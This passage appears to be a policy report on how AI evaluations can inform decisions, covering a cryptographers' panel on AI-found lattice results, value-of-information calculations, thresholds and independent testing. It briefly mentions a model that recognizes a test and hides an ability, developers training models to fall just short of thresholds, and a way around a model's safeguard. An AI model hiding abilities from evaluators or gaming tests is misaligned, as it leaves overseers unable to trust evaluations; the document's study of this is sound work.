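A third panel formed without a mandate. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers mathematical results about lattice cryptography that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography protects data by relying on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use it because they have to withstand future quantum computers. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

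Rumors spread, including a false one that RSA, an older and very widely used encryption system, had been broken. On the last weekend of the month, a website appeared for a Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), listing 21 members and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that an Anthropic employee broke the news and then had to explain that the group was independent of the company. The site did not say how the group would choose its cases or whether it had any formal authority. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that news of the group made people more alarmed, although it was set up to give calm advice.

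Anthropic published four papers on November 30, and the panel gave its verdict the same day. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on "module" lattices, the structured kind that both standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as about n^(O(log n)) for a fixed number, k, of building blocks, each of size n.

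With the help of AI models, the panel found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. The panel reached its finding by filling in what the formula leaves out. Both standards use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so n^(log n) alone comes to 256^8, or 2^64 operations, which is within reach of a large organization with ordinary computers. But the O in the exponent stands for a multiplying factor that grows with k, and the formula also omits other work the attack requires.

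The attack is important because of how the computation it requires grows with n. If n doubled to 512, the exponent in the simple version would rise only from 64 to 81, whereas it would double for a problem of exponential difficulty. Bigger blocks would therefore add much less security than one might expect. However, the two standards keep n at 256 and reach their higher security levels by adding blocks.

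CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. Its main advice was to keep moving to the new systems, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It also urged NIST to standardize alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

On December 3 NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organizations to move to them faster. NIST owns those standards and did its own assessment, so the panel may not have changed the agency's mind. Still, if the cryptographers had found a practical break, NIST probably could not have issued that statement three days later. A verdict that leaves a policy in place can be as instrumental as one that overturns it. The panel's verdict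 also reached people NIST does not speak for, such as a company deciding whether to postpone its upgrade.

The panel's obvious weakness was that the people best able to judge the attack had helped to build its target. The member list on CIRG's website includes Vadim Lyubashevsky, a co-designer of both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Chris Peikert, who developed some of the theory behind them. On his cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has criticized both men for resting claims of "very strong hardness guarantees" on a family of structured lattices that he thinks no expert should now trust. However, the panel advised developing rivals to the current standards, which a defensive designer would not do, and the papers were public, so others could check. A day later, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), published by the security firm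 Trail of Bits, also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

### The finding nobody could review

In a closely comparable case the same week, US agencies revealed on December 2 that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses. Neither the agencies nor the companies named an algorithm, but the companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public.

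Two experts drew different conclusions from the wording of an NSA advisory. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, noticed which algorithms the agency told operators to look for and concluded that a common family of 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or badly weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list and was less sure, because the agency had preferred the larger alternatives since at least 2025. Both are capable specialists, but the public text did not contain enough information to show which of them was right.

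Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. He believes that the cryptographers who know more have had to promise secrecy, and he fears that people will rush their upgrades and break important systems. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing an attack on a system still in use would help criminals first. But experts bound to secrecy can advise only the officials who briefed them, and everyone else has to trust those officials.

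### Could a panel judge biology or hacking as fast?

The lattice panel took only two weeks, partly because Anthropic gave it the complete results in advance. The panel also didn't have to debate whether the results were correct, because Anthropic had written the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The cryptographers could therefore spend their time on what the proofs meant.

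The result was also easy to apply to real-world use, because ML-KEM is the same mathematical object in a paper and in a browser, and cryptographers had already agreed on what counts as breaking it. NIST defines the lowest security level by comparison with guessing a 128-bit key, which takes up to 2^128 tries. The new attack needs far more operations than that. Even if the panel had overestimated the number by a factor of a trillion trillion, or about 2^80, it would still be more than 2^920.

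Some questions about hacking share most of these features. A second team can check the same afternoon whether an exploit works on a given version of a program. The dispute over Fable 5 in June was mainly about whether the way around its safeguard gave people anything they could not get from other models, which is nearly as narrow a question. A panel with Amazon's report and access to the models could probably have answered it within days, but the answer would have made a difference only if officials had been willing to wait that long.

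Broader questions about cyber risk are much less suitable. Whether a model will lead to more successful attacks on hospitals depends on how many criminals use it, how quickly hospitals install updates and what defenders do with the same model. Experts can't look up any of these as a cryptographer can look up n.

Biology has few of these features. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks to run and still could not rule out either no effect or a large one. There is no agreement on how much uplift is too much, so a panel would have no equivalent of 2^128 to measure against. With trial results this uncertain, a modest error in judgement could reverse the verdict. Full publication let Trail of Bits check the cryptographers' work within a day, but in biology it could be dangerous if the evidence included working instructions for a pathogen.

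A biology panel could still argue in front of the decision-makers and then record how its members split, as the FDA's committees do when two trials conflict. It would need longer than two weeks, and a vote of seven to four would probably reflect the panel's views more accurately than a statement all eleven could sign.

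## How could evaluations be designed to inform decisions better?

Before a government convenes a panel or pays for a trial, it can work out whether any result would change what it does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce someone's expected loss if they used it as well as possible. Expected loss is the average loss from a choice, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Officials can rarely put firm numbers on AI risks, but even rough estimates can help them decide which tests are worth running.

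### What a test is worth

Suppose an official has to either release a model or hold it back, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, and holding back a safe one would cause a loss of 5. The other two outcomes cause no loss. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so she holds it back.

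Now suppose she can order a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. She plans to release the model if the test clears it and hold it back otherwise.

1. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 to her expected cost.
2. The chance that the model is safe and the test flags it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which adds 0.09 × 5 = 0.45.
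3. Her expected cost is now 2.45, so the test saves her 4.5 − 2.45 = 2.05.

She should be willing to pay up to 2.05 for the test, including the cost of waiting for it.

If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, the ones it misses add 5 to the expected loss instead of 2, and the total from following the test is 5.45. Holding the model back whatever the result has an expected loss of 4.5, so she would do better to do that, and the test has no value for her decision. The two options break even when 10(1 − s) + 0.45 = 4.5, where s is the detection rate. This gives s = 0.595, or about 60%.

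| Test | Cost of following it | Cost of always holding | Best policy | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, clears 90% | 5.45 | 4.5 | Always hold | 0 |
| Catches 59.5%, clears 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 | Either | 0 |
| Catches 80%, clears 90% | 2.45 | 4.5 | Follow the test | 2.05 |
| Perfect | 0 | 4.5 | Follow the test | 4.5 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general rule that leads to the same answer. An official should release a model that passes the test only if the chance that a dangerous model passes, divided by the chance that an acceptable one does, is at most 1/(L × O). L is how many times worse a wrongful release is than a needless delay, and O is the odds of danger before the test. Here L is 20 and O is 1 to 9, so the limit is 0.45. The test that catches 80% of dangerous models meets it, with a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, but the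 test that catches 50% does not, with a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.

The weaker test could still help a colleague who thinks the chance of danger is only 3%. Without a test he would release the model, at an expected loss of 3. If he follows the weaker test, his expected loss falls to 1.99, because a flag raises his estimate of the chance of danger to about 13%, which is high enough for him to hold the model back. The test doesn't help her because its all-clears are too weak to reassure her. The better test would lower each one's expected loss by about 2, so they could agree to order it even while disagreeing about how likely the model is to be dangerous.

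A test that cannot change the choice must serve some other purpose, which may be a good one, such as helping hospitals decide how fast to update their software. But if the first official orders the 50% test, it flags the model, and she announces that she held the model back because of the result, she is using the test to justify what she would have done anyway.

### Naming the decision and the options

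A test's value also depends on the official's options. Suppose she can also release the model to vetted customers only, with a loss of 20 if it is dangerous and 2 if it is safe. Without a test, this restricted release is her best choice, with an expected loss of 3.8. With the 50% test, she would restrict a model that passed and hold back one that was flagged, which lowers the expected loss to 3.07. The test is therefore worth 0.73, whereas it was worth nothing when she could only release the model or hold it back.

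A tester therefore needs the list of options before choosing a test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who build evaluations at the company Pattern Labs, makes this the first step. It recommends asking who will use the result, whether it will be the only evidence, and whether experts will interpret it or a fixed rule will turn it into a verdict. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise tells evaluators to begin with why they are testing. The network brings together government testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, which is where most disagreements start.

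Kevin Wei, who works on evaluations at the research organization RAND, goes further in fitting tests to their users. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk to a Washington audience, Wei (2025) advises testers to pick capabilities that would get policymakers' attention and that policymakers can act on, for example through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. These may not be the most worrying capabilities in isolation.

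The advice about what policymakers can do follows directly from the value of information. The advice about attention is riskier, because a team that chooses a capability because it will alarm legislators is close to advocacy. Testers who look only for dangers that existing laws cover would also miss new dangers, although Wei allows for this by suggesting that testers point to new policies as well.

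Wei also describes a range of methods, from multiple-choice questions to uplift trials, in which each successive method is more realistic and more expensive. The date of the decision limits which of them a tester can use. An eight-week laboratory trial cannot inform a choice that officials must make within the 30 days allowed by the June executive order, and a multiple-choice test may give evidence too weak to change that choice. Sometimes no method is both fast enough and good enough, so officials have to decide without a useful test. The trial can then inform the decision about the next model.

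Naming the decision an evaluation is meant to inform stops people from treating its score as an answer to every question, as school staff did with student test scores in Weiss's example. It also makes the result less useful to people making other decisions, and some officials will resist it because a named decision-maker is easier to blame.

### Thresholds and responses fixed in advance

Once the options are clear, the decision-maker can say which results would lead to which option. Gekker and colleagues want people to argue about thresholds while designing the test, because a dispute after the results arrive is much more damaging. They say a good threshold is easy to measure, closely tied to the harm, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. One of their examples is a model writing code able to spread through a network and cause damage in 10% of attempts.

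*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard would require developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider. In a hypothetical example, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is improving novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2 came with no such rule.

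Registering in advance how a score will be interpreted makes it harder for anyone to move a threshold after seeing the score, or to attribute a decision to a test that didn't influence it. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the practice is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in other fields in which scientists said the practice made their projects longer and more stressful, but still recommended it.

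The main objection to fixed thresholds is that they go out of date. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning that its scores are too high for the tests to reveal much more. Every new model would soon have crossed a threshold tied to one of those tests. Poor testing can also lead to the opposite error, in which people notice late that a model has crossed a threshold, according to *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models testing over time.

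A threshold written in words, such as "can help a novice produce a virus", lasts longer than a score but is easier to argue about. A developer or regulator could use both, by keeping the written threshold and specifying a score on a particular test that counts as reaching it until a stated date. Gekker and colleagues already advise designers to estimate how long a set of tests will stay useful.

STREAM also lets evaluators change an interpretation they registered, as long as they disclose the change. That seems right, since new facts come up and a disclosed change is much less open to abuse than an undisclosed one.

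A developer that knows the exact score can also game it, for example by training the model to fall just short. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some test material private, so that developers cannot prepare their models for it. Keeping material private makes gaming harder, but outsiders then have more trouble finding mistakes in the test.

### Actor, harm and baseline

A threshold needs to specify who could do what, and compared with what. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, lists six things that a dangerous capability evaluation should measure. The table applies this list to UK AISI's April test of Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network.

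| What to measure | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and its threshold | Theft of data from a protected database; no threshold |
| The actor and what the actor already has | An attacker with a foothold in the network; skills and other tools unspecified |
| The bottleneck the model removes | Work that would take a human an estimated 20 hours |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
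| The constraints that remain | Getting the foothold, and evading defenders, whom the test left out |
| Possible use for defense | Outside this test, though Anthropic gave software companies the model to repair their systems |

The published result covers much of the list, but an official would still not know what the attacker could have done without the model. The same 20 hours of work might be too difficult for an amateur but routine for a criminal gang with its own specialists. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder that is already partly built. AI may add a few rungs, and their importance depends on how many are still missing.

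Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, the direct risk from a model, from marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond other available tools. Residual risk is their term for the risk a model adds if nobody gets past its safeguards. People who use different baselines can easily end up arguing about different questions. In the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued about marginal risk, while officials stressed how capable the model was.

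A clear statement of the actor and harm also makes it harder for advocates to overstate a result. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but it is little evidence of general reasoning ability. The paper also recommends that developers say before release which claims their evaluations support and why, at least for AI in critical areas such as healthcare.

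The drawback is that this takes many tests. Three kinds of attacker and four kinds of harm make twelve combinations, and a small institute will have to omit most of them. It should say which ones it omitted, because readers may otherwise assume it tested for those dangers and found nothing.

### Effort and uncertainty

The official's calculation depends on how often the test catches a dangerous model. Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports this rate, although testers can estimate it fairly directly by running the same procedure on a model already known to have the ability (a positive control). If they bring out the ability in only half of their attempts, the procedure would be too weak for the official in the example.

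The testers also need to know how often the procedure gives an alarming result for an acceptable model. Suppose it gives one for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean result then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. If the rate is 90% for both, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. Kaur also warns that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial.

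Fixed sets of prompts work well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model does so for 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, the official would need about 160 prompts without a harmful answer before she could release the model. If the dangerous model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, and the acceptable model still did so half as often, she would need about 16,000. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should admit that a benchmark run with no harmful answers cannot show that a model is safe, and say what other evidence they rely on.

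Positive controls have limits too. A model that recognizes the test may hide an ability that the control model showed. Testers also have no control model for a dangerous ability that no model has yet reached, such as replacing the experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. In that case, an estimate based on a weaker but related ability would at least give readers some evidence.

STREAM sets out 28 criteria for reporting evaluations, including the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how testers brought out the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but 63.7% when testers add software, raise its resource limits and keep the best of five attempts. A developer could publish only the lower score to reassure people, or only the higher one to impress customers.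 Publishing both scores with their conditions makes selective quotation easier to spot.

The International Network adds that testers who refine their methods during testing should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. All this documentation takes staff time just before a launch, when it is scarcest. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to reduce the work. They also say that their standard measures the quality of the report, not the quality of the test, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor evaluation.

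### Publishing whatever the result

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess and what becomes public. A promise to publish is therefore most useful if the tester and developer make it publicly before anyone has seen a score, because neither can then withhold an unwelcome result without breaking it.

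The promise has to make an exception for details that would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave these out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which adds a signed-off statement to the report. The public would still learn that an outside body had seen the full evidence. That body has to be free to refuse or qualify its statement, because otherwise it could only endorse the developer's conclusions.

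Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Since models can train on published tasks, a reasonable compromise is to publish the purpose, scoring rules, testing effort and result, but keep most tasks private.

The drawback is that some developers may refuse access to a tester they can't silence. A company confident in its model has less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be worth reporting. Testers would have to weigh the value of reporting a refusal against losing the chance to warn the company privately about a weakness before launch.

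### Who tests, who interprets and who decides

The official's calculation uses three kinds of numbers. Testers can estimate how often the test makes mistakes. An expert panel is better suited to estimating the chance of danger, which takes wider knowledge, including how many people would try to misuse the model. The costs of 100 and 5 are judgements about what society should accept, and in a democracy, people who answer to the public should make them.

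If one body supplies all three numbers, it can get almost any answer it wants by adjusting the one that outsiders are least able to check. A developer with a launch date may quietly assume a low chance of danger, and a ministry that wants a ban may assume an enormous cost. If different groups supply the numbers, each has to write its number down and pass it on, so critics can see which one they disagree with. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors for the American cyber tests, which would provide part of this separation.

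Few working examples exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits of this kind. It also notes that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders renewed access, so a review can soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

Developers still largely decide what access outside evaluators get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes company policies under which Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible". Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with it.

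Handing results from one group to another takes time and loses information. A tester who read the transcripts may know that a model was one command short of completing an attack, while the panel interpreting the results sees only a failure. Testers should therefore be able to comment on how others interpret their results. STREAM asks developers to report serious disagreements and how long their teams had to consider the results before release, so that readers can tell whether the judgement was rushed.

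### A graded recommendation

Leicht thinks evaluations would keep more of their influence if each led to a clear type of recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Skeptics would then find it harder to count every harmless release as a false alarm.

The ranges of probabilities over which each option is best can define the classes. Given the losses the official assigns to the possible outcomes of release, restricted release and holding back, each option has the lowest expected loss over a different range.

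| Chance that the model is dangerous | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.4% | Release without restrictions |
| About 2.4% to 13% | Release to vetted customers only |
| Above about 13% | Hold back |

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Full release has the same expected loss as restricted release when 100p = 20p + 2(1 − p), so the first boundary is p = 2/82, or about 2.4%. Restricted release has the same expected loss as holding the model back when 20p + 2(1 − p) = 5(1 − p), so the second boundary is p = 3/23, or about 13%. If the 50% test clears the model, the chance that it is dangerous is 5.8%, which puts it in the middle class, restricted release. If the test flags the model, the chance is 36%, and the recommendation is to hold it back.

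Real probability estimates would be too uncertain for such exact boundaries. A panel could give a range, such as "between 5% and 20%", and report that it covers two classes. The official would then know that she needs to either get better evidence or choose cautiously.

Evaluators have good reasons to hesitate to make recommendations. Leicht concedes that a recommendation goes beyond what a tester observes and may strain the tester's mandate. The Office of Technology Assessment kept both parties' respect partly by refusing to endorse legislation, and the *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific recommendations for similar reasons. Developers also may not invite back a private evaluator that recommends against release.

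Leicht answers that someone other than the tester can make the recommendation, such as a neutral group that combines several testers' results. The recommendation can also be conditional. A panel could write, "If you consider a wrongful release twenty times as bad as a needless delay, hold this model back." This leaves the value judgment to the official, who can substitute her own number if she disagrees with the twenty. A conditional recommendation protects neutrality fairly well but protects access to models much less, since it may annoy a developer just as much as an unconditional one. The risk of losing access is smaller for a tester with a legal or contractual right to examine the next model.

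A policymaker may have only a minute for the report. Wei recommends a short summary that ties the score to a concrete model of the risk, to thresholds and to possible responses. He also wants evaluators to show the total change over time, because if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, officials may approve every one without noticing how far the risk has risen.

### When nobody acts

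An evaluation can get all of these choices right and still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by a group that includes Stephen Casper, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organizations. It identified 211 adverse findings that might point to a credible danger, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

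The count probably understates the influence of testing, because a company that quietly fixes a weakness before launch, or fixes it without crediting the tester, would count as not responding. But in those cases the public can't tell whether the weakness was fixed, and the tester can't show that its work made a difference.

Sometimes an organisation has enough evaluation results but too little capacity to act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that evaluated its AI agent continuously and received findings every fortnight, but changed its live system only three times in five months. If repairs were the bottleneck, more testing would not have helped much, though the firm may have saved up its changes and released them together. A government that receives a warning every week but can change a rule only once a year has a similar problem, and might do better to hire people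 who can act on results than to pay for more evaluations.

The Belfer Center's group recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modeled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transportation. The least burdensome of these would be a duty to reply. The company or ministry named in the evaluation would have, say, a month to state publicly what it had done about a serious finding, or why it had done nothing. It could still ignore good evidence, but others could check its reasons.

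Before it starts testing, an institute can ask the minister which result would change her decision, although no procedure can make her care about the result. If she can't name such a result, the institute should probably run tests that could inform a decision that is still open.
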